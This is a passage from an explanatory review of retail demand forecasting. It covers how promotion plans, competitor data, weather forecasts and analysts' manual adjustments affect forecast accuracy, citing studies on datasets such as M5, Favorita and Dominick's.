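These gains depend on knowing prices and promotions in advance, because the "plan" is the record of what the retailer actually charged and promoted, including any price cuts it decided on at short notice. The problem grows with the horizon. In a test 52 weeks ahead, the plan still reduced TimesFM's error by 6 to 12% on the Dominick's categories, but few retailers know their prices that far ahead.

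Iyer and Dabbeeru also switched off the plan at forecasting time in models trained with it, setting prices to their regular level and removing all events. For single products in single stores, this raised the error of LightGBM, the tree-based model, by about 41% on Breakfast at the Frat and on frozen entrees, 34% on soft drinks, 6% on Favorita and less than 1% on M5. These figures probably overstate the plan's value, because a model with its plan switched off forecasts every week as an ordinary one, while a model trained without the plan would learn an average that includes promoted weeks.

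The M5 result probably has more to do with Walmart than with forecasting in general. Walmart is known for steady low prices, and this version of its data has prices but no promotion indicator. The plan had little effect in the Walmart data. For periods with something planned, switching off the plan lowered LightGBM's forecasts by 4% on M5, compared with 73% for Dominick's soft drinks.

Only the M5 and Favorita plans include holidays. On M5 the calendar mattered more than prices. Removing the whole plan raised LightGBM's error by 0.006, while setting prices to their regular level raised it by only 0.001. Removing events, food-assistance days or paydays changed the error by at most 0.019 on either data set, even though the M5 test period included Thanksgiving and Christmas. The Favorita test ran from late April to mid-August and missed both Christmas and Easter. An average over all days also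 hides much of a holiday's importance, since a shop that runs out of food on the day before Christmas will care more about the error on that day than about the average. Suppose a forecast is usually off by 10 units but by 30 on two holidays in a 28-day period. An indicator that brings the holiday error down to 10 cuts it by two thirds, but cuts the MAE for the period by only an eighth.

### Covariates in Chronos-2

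Ansari and colleagues report that outside signals substantially improved the forecasts of Amazon's Chronos-2 on 17 retail tasks. The tasks come from eight data sets, several of which appear at daily, weekly and monthly frequency. Daily forecasts cover 14 to 61 days, weekly forecasts 8 to 52 weeks, and monthly forecasts 12 months. Ansari and colleagues measured accuracy with a weighted quantile loss, so the gain applies to the whole range of outcomes and not only to the central forecast.

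The comparison does not isolate the effect of the signals, though, because the version with them also shared information between series, while the version without them forecast each series alone. Sharing improved the forecasts even on tasks with no outside signals, so some of the retail gain must come from sharing. The ranking of TabPFN-TS, another model that can use known future inputs, is better evidence for the signals themselves. By average error, it came fifth of 15 methods on all 100 tasks in the benchmark, but second on the 42 tasks with outside signals.

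Ansari and colleagues used Chronos-2 to forecast weekly sales over a quarter for stores of Rossmann, a European drugstore chain. Its forecast from past sales alone was nearly flat, with a wide range around it. When they added indicators for promotions, holidays and whether stores were open, the forecast followed the actual rises and falls. This is a best case, because they chose the task that showed the largest gain in retail. Part of that gain may come from knowing when a store would be closed.

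Giving a model the plan can also make its forecasts worse. When Iyer and Dabbeeru gave the plan to a small version of Mistral's Timestral, its error rose on eight of the nine data sets, including from 1.3 to 13.9 on analgesics. They had decided in advance to use the mean of the model's quantiles as the forecast, and a few extremely high upper quantiles dominated that mean. The median would have avoided this, but median forecasts tend to be too low when added up. The Temporal Fusion Transformer, which they trained with the plan but did not tune, was less accurate on M5, Favorita and analgesics than TimesFM was without the plan.

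### Promotion weeks and the weeks after them

Averaging forecast errors over all weeks mixes ordinary weeks with those affected by promotions. In *Enhancing Demand Forecasting in Retail*, Hewage, Perera and Bandara (2025) scored forecasts separately for normal, promotion and post-promotion weeks. They used 55 products from an American retailer, with 130 weeks for training and 26 for testing. The data are very probably the same public release as Breakfast at the Frat, so the large gains in the two studies are not independent evidence.

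Promotions had a large effect on sales at this retailer. Average weekly sales of a cereal in one store rose from 42 packets to 103, and sales of a frozen pizza from 18 to 61. The table gives the scaled error of four of the methods.

| Method | Normal weeks | Promotion weeks | Weeks after a promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing on raw sales | 1.15 | 1.41 | 0.84 |
| Base-lift | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.26 |
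| LightGBM with prices and promotions | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| The same, with a label for each type of week | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.28 |

The first two rows come closest to a test with and without promotion data, because both methods use exponential smoothing. The base-lift method smooths sales from normal weeks only, then adds the product's average uplift or subtracts its average dip. This cut the error by 30% in promotion weeks and by 38% in normal weeks, where past promotions no longer inflated the forecast.

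LightGBM was better still in promotion weeks, with an error 29% below base-lift's. Its inputs included the size of each discount and whether the product had a display or an advertisement, and it was trained on all products together. In normal weeks it did no better than base-lift. A retailer with a well-maintained base-lift system can therefore expect most of the benefit of a machine-learning model to come in promotion weeks. The two neural networks in the study did badly throughout, although one of them, WaveNet, had come second in a Kaggle contest on Favorita's data. Hewage and colleagues left all models at their default settings, which may explain the poor results.

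The figures for the weeks after a promotion are less trustworthy. Sales in those weeks averaged 24% below the baseline. LightGBM forecast a dip of 23% when it had the label for the type of week, but less than 1% without it. However, Hewage and colleagues identify a post-promotion week by comparing its actual sales with the baseline. They appear to have labelled the test weeks in the same way, in which case the label itself showed that sales had fallen. A retailer could instead mark the first week after every promotion, but the gain would be smaller because some of those weeks have no dip.

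Other evidence suggests that models do not learn on their own that sales dip after a promotion. When Iyer and Dabbeeru added an artificial promotion with a 20% price cut to ordinary periods, their neural network's forecast for the promoted period rose, as it should. On six of eight data sets, the forecast for the following period also rose, even though shoppers who had stocked up would be buying less then.

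### Heavily promoted products and the average of two models

A retailer with a promotion plan still has to choose a model that uses it well. Iyer and Dabbeeru compared a tuned LightGBM model with their own tuned neural network, giving both the promotion plan. They counted a price as cut when it was at least 5% below the product's most common price of the previous year.

In price-cut weeks, LightGBM was clearly more accurate than the network on five of the six Dominick's categories. The two were level on the sixth, on M5 and on Breakfast at the Frat, and the network was ahead on Favorita, where a promotion indicator replaces the missing prices. Among products whose price was cut in at least a quarter of all periods, LightGBM was ahead on six of the nine data sets and the network on two. The researchers picked four of the Dominick's categories because an early version of the network had done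 badly on them, which somewhat biases the comparison against the network.

Averaging the two forecasts worked better than choosing between them. For products with frequent price cuts, the simple average was clearly more accurate than LightGBM on eight data sets and clearly less accurate on none. In price-cut periods, it was more accurate on six and less accurate on one. Averaging helps because the two models make different mistakes. If one forecasts 20 tubs too many and the other 12 too few, their average is 4 too high.

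Over all products, the average had the lowest error of the three in 22 of 27 comparisons. On later data that the researchers had kept out of the final tuning, it was the best of the three on only three of eight data sets, but never the worst. For soft drinks and snack crackers, a method that ignores promotions had a lower overall error than the average. This method applied exponential smoothing at every level and then reconciled the forecasts, and it did better because it was accurate on store and chain totals.

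### The M5 and Kaggle competitions

Before these studies, much of the evidence came from public competitions. Competition results show which entries forecast best, but an entry that used promotion data usually differed from the rest in many other ways.

In the 2020 M5 competition, entrants forecast 28 days of sales for Walmart products in ten stores. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2022), in *M5 accuracy competition*, report that the winner's error was 22.4% lower than that of the best benchmark, exponential smoothing on past sales. The winner averaged several LightGBM models that also used prices and calendar events. Not all of the improvement came from those signals, because the winner also gained from pooling data across products and combining models. Switching off the plan in the test changed LightGBM's M5 error by less than 1%, which suggests that these other advantages mattered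 more, at least for single products.

In *Kaggle forecasting competitions*, Bojer and Meldgaard (2021) review six contests that Kaggle ran before it hosted M5, including ones on sales at Walmart, Rossmann and Favorita. They conclude that combinations of models trained across many series tended to beat separate models for each series. The 2014 Walmart contest was an exception. Its winner relied mainly on standard time-series methods and corrected for Christmas falling on a different day of the sales week each year.

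Potapczynski and colleagues tested ApolloPFN, a network trained only on artificial time series, on the M5 data in 2026. They gave it prices and calendar events and compared it with Sundial and Chronos-Large, two models that used past sales alone. The forecasts covered 28 days, 52 weeks and 24 months, each from a single starting date. ApolloPFN beat both sales-only models in nine of twelve comparisons. In daily forecasts for a product category across a state, for example, its error was 0.500, compared with 0.565 for the better of the two.

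The model that used the signals did worse than Sundial on daily forecasts for single products, the ones a store manager would most want it to get right. Its store-level error was 0.874, compared with 0.815 for Sundial. Because the models also differ in other ways, this result cannot show that the signals were useless, but they were not enough to make up for whatever Sundial did better.

In a second experiment, which used only ApolloPFN, the researchers mixed random noise into half of the model's outside signals and measured how much worse its state-level forecasts became.

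| Forecast | Error, product category | Error, single product |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 0.500 → 0.657 (+31%) | 0.875 → 0.896 (+2%) |
| Weekly | 1.275 → 1.795 (+41%) | 1.497 → 1.566 (+5%) |
| Monthly | 2.088 → 2.455 (+18%) | 2.721 → 2.868 (+5%) |

False information can hurt a forecast more than missing information, so these figures do not estimate how much the signals add, but the difference between the columns is still informative. A holiday or a food-assistance payment affects many products in a category at once, and their random variation partly cancels out in the total, so the effect is easy to see. In the sales of one product, random variation hides the effect. Calendar data at a retailer like Walmart may therefore be more useful for staffing and warehouse planning than for ordering individual products.

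### Rival brands in the same shop

When a supermarket promotes one brand of ice cream, it usually sells less of the others. The retailer runs all these promotions, so it can enter them in its forecasts as known inputs as far ahead as its promotion calendar goes, but the large number of them makes this difficult.

Dominick's cheese category contained 657 products over the life of the data. A model for one cheese could use the price and promotion indicator of each of the other 656, or 1,312 candidate variables. Adding last week's values, to allow for stockpiling, doubles the number. Iyer and Dabbeeru trained their Dominick's models on 156 weeks. An ordinary regression with more coefficients than weeks can fit past sales perfectly even if none of the variables matters, and its forecasts will be poor. Testing the variables one at a time does not solve the problem, because even if all 1,312 were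 irrelevant, about 66 would pass a test at the 5% significance level by chance.

In *The value of competitive information in forecasting FMCG retail product sales and the variable selection problem*, Huang, Fildes and Soopramanien (2014) tested two ways to reduce the number of competitor variables. (FMCG stands for fast-moving consumer goods.) The first uses statistical selection to keep only the most relevant rival prices and promotions. The second condenses all of them into a few indexes, each a weighted combination of many variables, much as a single figure could summarise how heavily the shop is discounting ice cream this week. They then added the selected variables or the indexes to a regression on the product's own price, promotions and past sales. Both approaches forecast better than the usual industry method, and better than the same kind of regression with only the product's own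 data.

Products in other categories might matter too, since a promotion on cones could increase ice cream sales. The 28 Dominick's categories hold about 17,800 products, so including them all gives more than 35,000 candidate prices and promotion indicators for each product a retailer wants to forecast.

Ma, Fildes and Huang (2016), in *Demand forecasting with high dimensional data*, first identified the categories likely to influence a product and then used the LASSO in several stages to choose variables. Adding data on other products' promotions improved accuracy by 12.6% over a model with only the product's own data. About 95% of that improvement came from products in the same category. Other categories added less than one percentage point and required much more data and computing, so for most retailers it is sensible to use promotion data only from the product's own category.

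Newer models may need less careful selection of inputs. Potapczynski and colleagues gave ApolloPFN one input unrelated to sales for every two genuine ones. Its errors for single products changed by 2% or less, although its weekly category errors rose by 3 to 7%. But handling a few useless inputs is much easier than handling thousands, and ApolloPFN was trained with at most 64 inputs, so a retailer with 1,312 variables would still have to choose which to give it.

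### Rival shops

We can learn little from the gains above about how much competitors' prices would improve forecasts, because none of the data sets Iyer and Dabbeeru used from four retailers includes those prices. The Rossmann data give the distance to the nearest competing store, but not what that store sells or when it runs promotions. The evidence on how much data about competitors' promotions improve forecasts is therefore much weaker than the evidence for a retailer's own promotions.

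A rival's regular promotions are also partly reflected in a store's sales history. If the supermarket across the road discounts ice cream every fourth week, a model can learn that pattern from the store's own sales. Data on the rival improve the forecast only when its promotions are irregular, they take a noticeable share of sales, and the store learns of them before placing its order.

Most retailers get competitor price data through price monitoring. They, or a firm they hire, collect prices from rivals' websites, apps and leaflets and match them to their own products. Matching is easy for a branded tub of ice cream but difficult for own-label goods, which have no exact equivalent elsewhere. A website may also show a different price from the local store, or leave out discounts for loyalty scheme members.

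Delay also limits how much competitor data can help. Suppose a rival's offer runs from Thursday to Wednesday. The monitoring service finds the new price on Thursday night, and the forecast changes on Friday. The next order the store can still alter arrives on Monday, so the information helps with only the last three of the offer's seven days.

That delay can remove more than half the benefit of monitoring a rival's prices. Suppose the store normally sells 100 tubs a week but loses 20 of those sales, spread evenly over the week, whenever the rival has an offer, which happens in one week out of four on no fixed schedule. A forecast of 100 every week has an average error of 5 tubs from this cause. Knowing about every offer in advance would remove the whole error, while monitoring that corrects only the last three days of the week would remove 3/7 of it, or about 2 tubs. A researcher who tests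 the signal on past data, with every rival price attached to the day it applied, will measure an improvement of the full 5 tubs. For a fair test, the retailer has to record when it learned of each price as well as when the price took effect.

Leaflets that come out a few days before an offer starts shorten the delay. Beyond that, a retailer has to guess a rival's plans, for example from the dates of the rival's offers last year, because it is not allowed to ask. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat an exchange of pricing intentions as a restriction of competition "by object", so an authority can find an infringement without showing any effect on the market. One company telling another its plans can be enough, even if it gets nothing in return.

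The same guidelines cover exchanges through a third party. An ice cream manufacturer, for example, often helps to pay for promotions at several chains and knows all their promotion calendars. If it passes one chain's future prices to another, all three companies may be breaking the law. A shared forecasting or pricing service that passes on such prices creates a similar risk. A retailer is allowed to monitor the prices its rivals publish and respond to them independently. A rival's price is therefore normally a past-only input in forecasting software.

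## Does weather help when the weather must itself be forecast?

Before placing an order, a retailer can see a weather forecast but usually not a rival's prices. The forecast may be wrong, though, and studies disagree about how much it helps. Weather forecasts cut a large online fashion retailer's sales forecast errors by about a tenth. In a Walmart contest about storms, the winner gained little from weather data, even though the organisers supplied the actual weather rather than a forecast. Most of the difference probably comes from what each was forecasting.

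### How weather moves sales

Heavy snow keeps customers away from shops, rain sends some from open-air shopping streets to covered malls, and a warm weekend changes what they buy. In *Sellin' in the Rain*, Roth Tran (2022) measured such effects in daily sales from more than 100 American stores of a clothing and sporting goods brand between April 2010 and December 2013.

The same weather can be good for sales in one season and bad in another. Compared with a day at 70 to 75°F, a day at 45 to 60°F seemed to lower the brand's sales in summer and raise them in winter, so an average over the year could show no effect. Roth Tran therefore used the LASSO to select the variables that best predicted sales from a long list of candidates, such as temperature in summer in the Southeast, or temperature multiplied by rainfall in the Northeast. Together, the selected variables form an index of how favourable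 each day's weather was for each store.

When the index was one standard deviation above average, sales at indoor stores were 5.6% higher. Customers switching between indoor and outdoor stores offset only about a sixth of weather's immediate effect. Neither the following weeks nor the website made up for sales lost to bad weather. Gains from good weather were less lasting, and lower sales in the surrounding weeks may have cancelled much of them. A forecaster for this brand should not expect a catch-up after a rainy week, but might expect a dip after a sunny one.

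Food sales, by contrast, rise before a storm as customers stock up, then return to normal within days, according to NRF (2024), the American retail trade body. A supermarket therefore needs an indicator for the days before a storm, much as it does for the days before a holiday. Restaurants and petrol stations lose sales they do not recover.

The effect of weather on sales also depends on local habits. Roth Tran found that snow reduced sales less in places that were used to it. According to a trade figure cited in *Accounting for Climate When Determining the Impact of Weather on Retail Sales* (Dimitrov, Chenavaz and Escobar, 2023), bicycle sales fell by 16% in Chicago and rose by 22% in Phoenix when the temperature dropped by 8°F in mid-April. A model that estimates one temperature effect for all stores would average these two responses and forecast both cities badly.

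### Weather or season?

The calendar already captures normal summer warmth, so weather data can add only the difference from the seasonal norm. If the norm for a week is 24°C and the forecast is 29°C, the new information is the extra 5 degrees.

Dimitrov and colleagues tested how much this distinction matters with two years of weekly sales from 200 French hypermarkets. For each of 29 product categories, they regressed sales on temperature, first without and then with an indicator for the week of the year. Adding the indicator removed the apparent weather effect in some categories and revealed one in others. Controlling for the time of year is sound, but their list of sensitive categories is weak evidence. Their regressions also hold the number of units sold constant, so they measure how temperature affects spending for a given number of units. They don't show whether people buy more ice cream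 when it is warmer, which is most of what a retailer would want to know.

Two years of sales history also give a poor idea of what is normal for a given week. If one of two Julys was very hot, the week-of-year indicator will include part of the heat's effect on sales as if it were seasonal. Weather records go back much further than most sales data, and Roth Tran used 30 years of them to calculate the normal weather for each date, giving some weight to the two weeks on either side.

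*The impact of daily weather on retail sales* (Badorf and Hoberg, 2020) used regression to relate daily weather to sales in physical shops, while *It's the Weather* (Rose and Dolega, 2022) used a random forest, which averages many decision trees. With data from over 2,000 shops of one English high-street chain, Rose and Dolega found that weather had the largest effects in spring and summer, and that wind was consistently the most influential condition. Health foods appeared to be the most weather-dependent category, which is hard to explain by weather alone. Some of that may be seasonal, since people start diets in January and before their summer holidays.

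### The fashion retailer and the storm contest

The best evidence for using weather data comes from Steinker, Hoberg and Thonemann (2017), in *The Value of Weather Information for E-Commerce Operations*. They added sunshine, temperature and rain to the sales forecasts of Europe's largest online fashion retailer, which Bdaily's *Consumers shop online less when it is sunny, finds research* (2018) identifies as Zalando. Errors in the sales forecasts fell by 8.6% to 12.2% on average and by up to 50.6% on summer weekends. Steinker and colleagues report using weather forecasts, so these figures are more realistic than results from a test with recorded weather.

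Much of the benefit may come from a few days. A summer has about 26 weekend days, or 7% of the year. If errors on those days were average in size, halving them would reduce the year's average error by about 3.6%, roughly a third of the total gain. A warehouse can also easily have the wrong number of staff on those days. The University of Cologne's *What role does weather play in e-commerce operations?* estimates that one warehouse could save several hundred thousand euros.

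Zalando's customers ordered less in good weather, presumably because they were outdoors, but Roth Tran found that the sporting goods brand's website sold more when the weather favoured its stores. Both results may hold, because weather that suits a store is not always sunny, and a brand with its own shops may gain online orders from people who have just visited one. A retailer therefore cannot assume that weather which reduces its shop sales will raise its online sales.

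The evidence on the other side comes from the 2015 contest *Walmart Sales in Stormy Weather*, which Bojer and Meldgaard (2020) describe in *Learnings from Kaggle's Forecasting Competitions*, an earlier version of their contest review. The organisers removed sales from three days before to three days after extreme weather events, and entrants had to fill the gaps for 111 products in 44 stores. Entrants could see the recorded weather and the sales before and after each gap.

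The winner first estimated normal sales from the date alone. A regression pooled across products and stores then modelled departures from normal, using holidays, weekdays, and indicators for heavy rain or unusual temperatures. The winner reported that the weather data did not improve the forecasts by much, and other leading entrants agreed. This is surprising for a contest about storms, particularly because entrants had the actual weather, which no real store has in advance. However, the finding rests on entrants' accounts of their models rather than a published comparison with and without weather.

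Other contests in the same review give little more support for using weather data. In the 2014 Walmart contest, which required forecasts of weekly department sales up to 39 weeks ahead, the entrants in first, second and fourth place ignored the temperatures provided, while the third-placed entrant adjusted for warm days. The winner of the Rossmann contest used rainfall and maximum temperature, but with so many other inputs that nobody can tell how much the weather data contributed.

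### What a temperature forecast is worth

A temperature forecast helps to the extent that it is more accurate than the seasonal norm. Suppose again that a shop's daily ice cream sales rise by b units for each degree, and that everything else causes errors with a standard deviation of σ. If the temperature forecast's errors have variance s², the sales forecast's errors have variance σ² + b²s². The seasonal norm's errors have a larger variance, t², so using the temperature forecast instead reduces the sales error variance by b²(t² − s²). The table gives the results for b = 5, t = 4 and σ = 20.

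| Temperature the shop uses | Typical miss (degrees) | Sales error (units) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal norm | 4 | 28.3 | |
| Good short-range forecast | 1.5 | 21.4 | −24% |
| Poor long-range forecast | 3.8 | 27.6 | −2% |
| Actual temperature | 0 | 20.0 | −29% |

A short-range weather forecast delivers most of the improvement that perfect knowledge of the weather would bring. It need not be very accurate to be useful, because variance depends on the square of the error. If the seasonal norm typically misses the actual temperature by 4 degrees, a forecast that misses by 2 degrees provides three quarters of the possible reduction in variance.

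The calculation assumes that sales respond linearly to temperature and that the shop knows b. The first assumption failed at Zalando, where good weather reduced orders much more than bad weather raised them. The calculation also assumes that errors in the temperature forecast average zero and are unrelated to other errors in the sales forecast. But a storm that forecasters miss may also close roads, causing both kinds of error at once.

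The formula also leaves out the information about weather already contained in recent sales. During a hot spell, a forecast based on yesterday's sales already reflects some of the heat's effect, so adding weather data for the next day improves the forecast less than the table suggests. Weather data are most useful when the weather is about to change.

### Why a total gains more than one product

Suppose the 5 units per degree are spread evenly over 25 ice cream products, so each sells 0.2 units more per degree. If their other errors are unrelated, each has a standard deviation of 4, which gives the same 20 for the total. Knowing the actual temperature would cut the error for the total by 29%, from 28.3 to 20, but the error for a single product by only 2%, from 4.08 to 4. As with holidays, random variation hides the effect in the sales of one product.

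This probably explains most of the gap between the two main studies. Steinker and colleagues forecast the volume of orders at a very large retailer, while contest entrants forecast daily sales of individual products in individual stores. Weather data does not always improve forecasts of totals more, though. Hot weather raises sales of ice cream and lowers sales of soup, so the effects partly cancel in a supermarket's total food sales.

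Combining days into longer periods can also hide weather. Soret, Martínez-Botí and colleagues (2025), in *Sub-seasonal and seasonal climate predictions for a sporting goods retailer company*, describe January 2021 in Spain, which began with the snowstorm Filomena and ended with an unusually warm week. In some regions the month's average temperature was close to normal, even though the sports chain Decathlon had run short of winter equipment during the storm. By contrast, Steinker and Hoberg, in *Online Sales on a Rainy Day*, found only a modest day-to-day effect but attributed up to 15% of the variability in weekly online orders to weather.

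The product matters as much as the level. For Decathlon's winter sports goods in northern Spain, departures from the norm in weekly sales and temperature had a correlation of −0.71. Knowing the temperature exactly would therefore account for about half of the variance in the sales departures (0.71² ≈ 0.5). Few grocery products depend on the weather that much.

### Training on observed weather

Retailers usually have years of recorded weather but no record of past forecasts, so the easy option is to train a demand model on the recorded weather and then feed it live forecasts. Meteorologists use a similar method, called perfect prognostic, to turn a weather model's output into local forecasts. The American Meteorological Society's *Perfect prognostic* attributes the name to the practice of treating that output as perfect. The alternative, known as model output statistics, is to train on the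 forecasts that the weather model actually produced.

Treating weather forecasts as perfect makes a sales model adjust too much for the weather. Suppose that long-range temperature forecasts vary as much as real temperatures but have a correlation of only 0.5 with them. When such a forecast is 8 degrees above the seasonal norm, the actual temperature will on average be only 4 degrees above it. A sales model trained on recorded weather adds 5 units per degree, so it adds 40 units when 20 would be right on average. Over many days its error is 28.3 units, the same as if the shop had used the seasonal norm. A model trained on past forecasts adds 2.5 units per forecast degree, and its error is 26.5 units.

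At longer range, the overreaction makes the shop's sales forecast worse than if it had used no weather forecast at all. ECMWF, the European weather centre, explains that the error of an uncorrected forecast eventually levels off 41% above that of the seasonal average. In the ice cream example, that means a typical temperature error of 5.7 degrees and a sales error of 34.6 units.

A National Weather Service comparison of US rain forecasts shows the same tendency. Equations trained on observed weather gave rain probabilities that were too high, especially further ahead, while those trained on weather-model output moved towards the local average as the horizon grew. The comparison covered only three places in an unusually dry winter, which would make any high probability look wrong.

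A model trained on recorded weather also underestimates its forecast errors. Its training errors have a standard deviation of 20 units, so it sets the 90% quantile 25.6 units above its central forecast. If the temperature forecasts used in practice miss by 3.8 degrees, the standard deviation rises to 27.6 units, and demand stays below that quantile on only about 82% of days.

Archived weather forecasts solve both problems if the retailer matches them to the demand forecast's horizon in both training and testing, so that the model learns how much weight to give them. Weather companies sell such archives, and AccuWeather's *Retail · Forecast, Historical & Historical Forecast Data* advertises one to retailers. *TimeHF 2.0* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a forecasting system at the Chinese retailer JD that already uses only weather forecasts issued no later than the time of the demand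 forecast. The paper's test of the system without structured outside data removed campaign schedules and page views along with weather, so it does not isolate the effect of weather.

An archive of past forecasts goes out of date when the weather model improves. ECMWF reports fewer large errors in its temperature forecasts since an upgrade in November 2024. A sales model trained on older forecasts would give the new ones too little weight. Weather centres address this by running the current model on past dates. Soret and colleagues used such reruns covering 1981 to 2017 to correct the seasonal forecasts they supplied to Decathlon.

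### Orders placed before any useful forecast

Many weather-sensitive goods come from distant factories, and delivery can take much longer than the period that weather forecasts cover. Verstraete, Aghezzaf and Desmet (2019) address this case in *A data-driven framework for predicting weather impact*. For the near future, they use a regression with the available weather data. For later periods, they run the same regression on the weather of past years and fit a distribution to the resulting sales totals.

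A retailer that orders paddling pools in January can calculate what this summer's sales would be under the weather of each of the last 30 summers. If 27 of the 30 totals are 5,000 pools or fewer, then 5,000 is roughly the 90% quantile of sales when only the weather varies. The retailer still has to add the other sources of error, or the range will be too narrow, and it may want to give recent summers more weight because the climate is warming. The calculation shows how much stock the retailer would need to cover a hot summer and how much it might have left after a cool one, but it doesn't make the central forecast more accurate.

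Past weather data can also correct the baseline without a weather forecast. In 2018 the summer heat came late to Spain, and Decathlon's early sales of flip-flops were low. Because the supply process adjusted deliveries to recent sales, it sent little stock to Spanish warehouses. When the heat arrived, the flip-flops were in other countries. A model that included June's temperatures could have attributed the poor start to cool weather and kept its July forecast unchanged.

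Decathlon later tried forecasts for the coming weeks and months. For a year, the managers of four Spanish stores received them and discussed them at monthly meetings. Sales at these stores rose significantly compared with four similar stores, but Soret and colleagues could not publish the figures. The meetings may account for part of the improvement, since the managers of the other stores did not have such meetings.

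Weather forecasts for more than a fortnight ahead will probably improve sales forecasts only modestly. If temperature explains half the variance in winter sports sales, a temperature forecast that has a correlation of 0.3 with the actual temperature explains only 0.5 × 0.3², or 4.5%, of the variance in sales.

### How far ahead AI weather models can see

AI models trained on past weather now match or beat traditional physics-based ones at medium range, roughly three days to two weeks ahead. ECMWF's *Forecaster User Guide* for the period since May 2026 covers both the centre's AI model and its physics-based one. *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) explains that most of these AI models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, and that their forecasts can get worse when live data differ even modestly from it.

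Extra forecast range helps a shop, but only a little. In *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts* (2026), Polichtchouk, Clare and colleagues steered the large-scale patterns in ECMWF's physics-based model towards an AI forecast. The model could then forecast with the same accuracy 12 to 18 hours further ahead outside the tropics, and up to a day and a half further ahead within them. A European supermarket that orders five days ahead would get roughly the accuracy it used to get a little over four days ahead. If temperature errors grow by 0.3 degrees a day, an 18-hour gain might reduce the typical temperature error from 2.5 degrees to about 2.3, and the sales error in the ice cream example from 23.6 units to about 23.

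Progress beyond two weeks is less certain. *Evaluation of medium range machine learning models for sub-seasonal prediction* (2026) tested two AI models, GraphCast and FourCastNetV2, on 38 years of past dates. By the third week their skill outside the tropics had dropped, and most of what remained was in the tropics and over the oceans, though neither model was designed for such long horizons. *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (2026) reports better results from using machine learning to correct existing forecasts. On 20 November 2025, one of its systems predicted the cold spell that reached the eastern United States in mid-December, which ECMWF's corrected forecast missed. One success is little evidence of how often such forecasts are right. Even a reliable one would describe a whole week, which could help a chain decide where to send winter coats but not how much ice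 cream to order for a Saturday.

Retailers should also check whether an AI weather model achieves its low long-range error by smoothing its forecasts. *Learning to Advect* (2026) finds that the models with the lowest long-range errors smooth more, so they predict fewer extremes. Smoothed forecasts suit a sales model with a straight-line response to weather, but not one with a threshold, such as Fildes and colleagues' barbecue predictor, because they will seldom go above 20 degrees in a cool month. A retailer can avoid this problem by using an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions, and applying the threshold to each forecast separately. If 15 of 50 forecasts predict barbecue weather on Saturday, and the shop sells an extra 40 packs of sausages on such days, it should add 0.3 × 40, or 12 packs, to its central forecast.

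## What goes wrong when analysts feed in events by hand?

Retailers let analysts change forecasts because analysts hear about events that are not in any database, such as a week-long closure of the road outside a supermarket or a new date for the summer fair at the school next door. A model cannot allow for these events unless someone enters them. But analysts also act on much weaker information, and they can enter good information badly. In one experiment, people who knew the average effect of promotions still forecast well below it. In data from a drug company, analysts who had made a badly mistaken adjustment were more likely than usual to make another the next month.

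In *Against your better judgment?*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) asked mostly American forecasters in many industries how they use judgement. The published version covers 149 forecasters, but the figures below come from a longer working paper that covers 120. On average, these forecasters used a statistical method alone for only a quarter of their forecasts, adjusted a statistical forecast for a third, averaged a statistical forecast with a judgemental one for 18%, and used judgement alone for the rest. The table shows how many called each reason for using judgement important or extremely important.

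| Reason | Share of forecasters |
|---|---|
| Promotions and advertising | 51% |
| Price changes | 46% |
| Holidays | 36% |
| Own stock shortages | 33% |
| Competitors' promotions and advertising | 21% |
| Weather | 17% |
| Competitors' stock shortages | 16% |
| Sporting events | 12% |

The top three are things a retailer knows in advance and a model can learn from data. Many of these forecasters had no private information about the event and were making up for gaps in their software. *Human judgment*, another chapter of the Kolassa textbook, says this reason for adjusting forecasts is increasingly outdated, since good promotion models now exist. Competitors' activity ranks lower, perhaps because forecasters seldom hear of it in time.

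Analysts also adjust forecasts for reasons other than accuracy. In the survey, 63% said they adjust forecasts to reflect the relative costs of forecasting too much and too little, which confuses predicting demand with deciding how much to order. More than half said that senior managers change their forecasts, sometimes without consulting them. Petropoulos, Fildes and Goodwin add in *Do 'big losses' in judgmental adjustments to statistical forecasts affect experts' behaviour?* that managers may adjust a forecast to feel that it is theirs, particularly if they distrust the software.

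In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) describe some of these problems at four companies based in Britain. Forecasters at a food manufacturer adjusted 91% of their forecasts, often by tiny amounts, as if to show they were doing their job. A consultant told the researchers that review meetings change more of the forecasts that come up early, before people get tired. A national retailer's four forecasters adjusted only about 8% of their forecasts, but they had over 26,000 a week, so each made about 520 adjustments and had less than five minutes for each one in a 40-hour week.

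### Errors in the event record

To estimate an event's uplift well, a model needs a complete and consistent record of past events.

People tend to record an event when they notice its effect. Suppose five school fairs multiplied the supermarket's ice cream sales by 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4, and the analyst logged only the last two. The true average is 1.2, but the model estimates 1.35. For a Saturday with normal sales of 20 tubs, it forecasts 27 instead of 24. The three unlogged fairs also count as ordinary days and slightly raise the baseline.

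Selective logging can even make an event that has no effect appear to raise sales. If daily sales average 20 tubs with a standard deviation of 5, and the analyst logs the event only on days with above-average sales, those days will average about 24 tubs, so the event will seem to raise sales by 20%.

A flag added after the event causes a different problem. Suppose one Saturday in five has a local event and sells 30 tubs, while the others sell 20. If the analyst flags these events the following Monday, a model will look excellent when tested on past data, because that data includes every flag. In live use, the flag is still missing when the store places its order, so the model forecasts 20 tubs for every Saturday. The average is 22, so the late flags have biased the live forecasts downwards. A model without flags would at least have forecast the average. The post-promotion labels in the study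 by Hewage and colleagues probably had the same fault.

Analysts need to use labels consistently. If three analysts log the same kind of fair as "school event", "fête" and "local", a model treats it as three kinds of event. With 12 fairs in total and a standard deviation of 0.4 in the log uplift, the standard error is 0.12 if the fairs share one label, but 0.2 for each label if they are split evenly across three. The opposite mistake is to use "promo" for both a small price cut and a half-price offer with a display, which gives an average uplift that is too high for the first and too low for the second.

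Written notes often fail to solve this. In the survey, 69% of forecasters said they document their reasons for adjusting. But in the companies Fildes and Goodwin studied, many of the reasons were written in unintelligible shorthand, and none were sorted into categories that anyone could look up later.

### Counting a promotion twice

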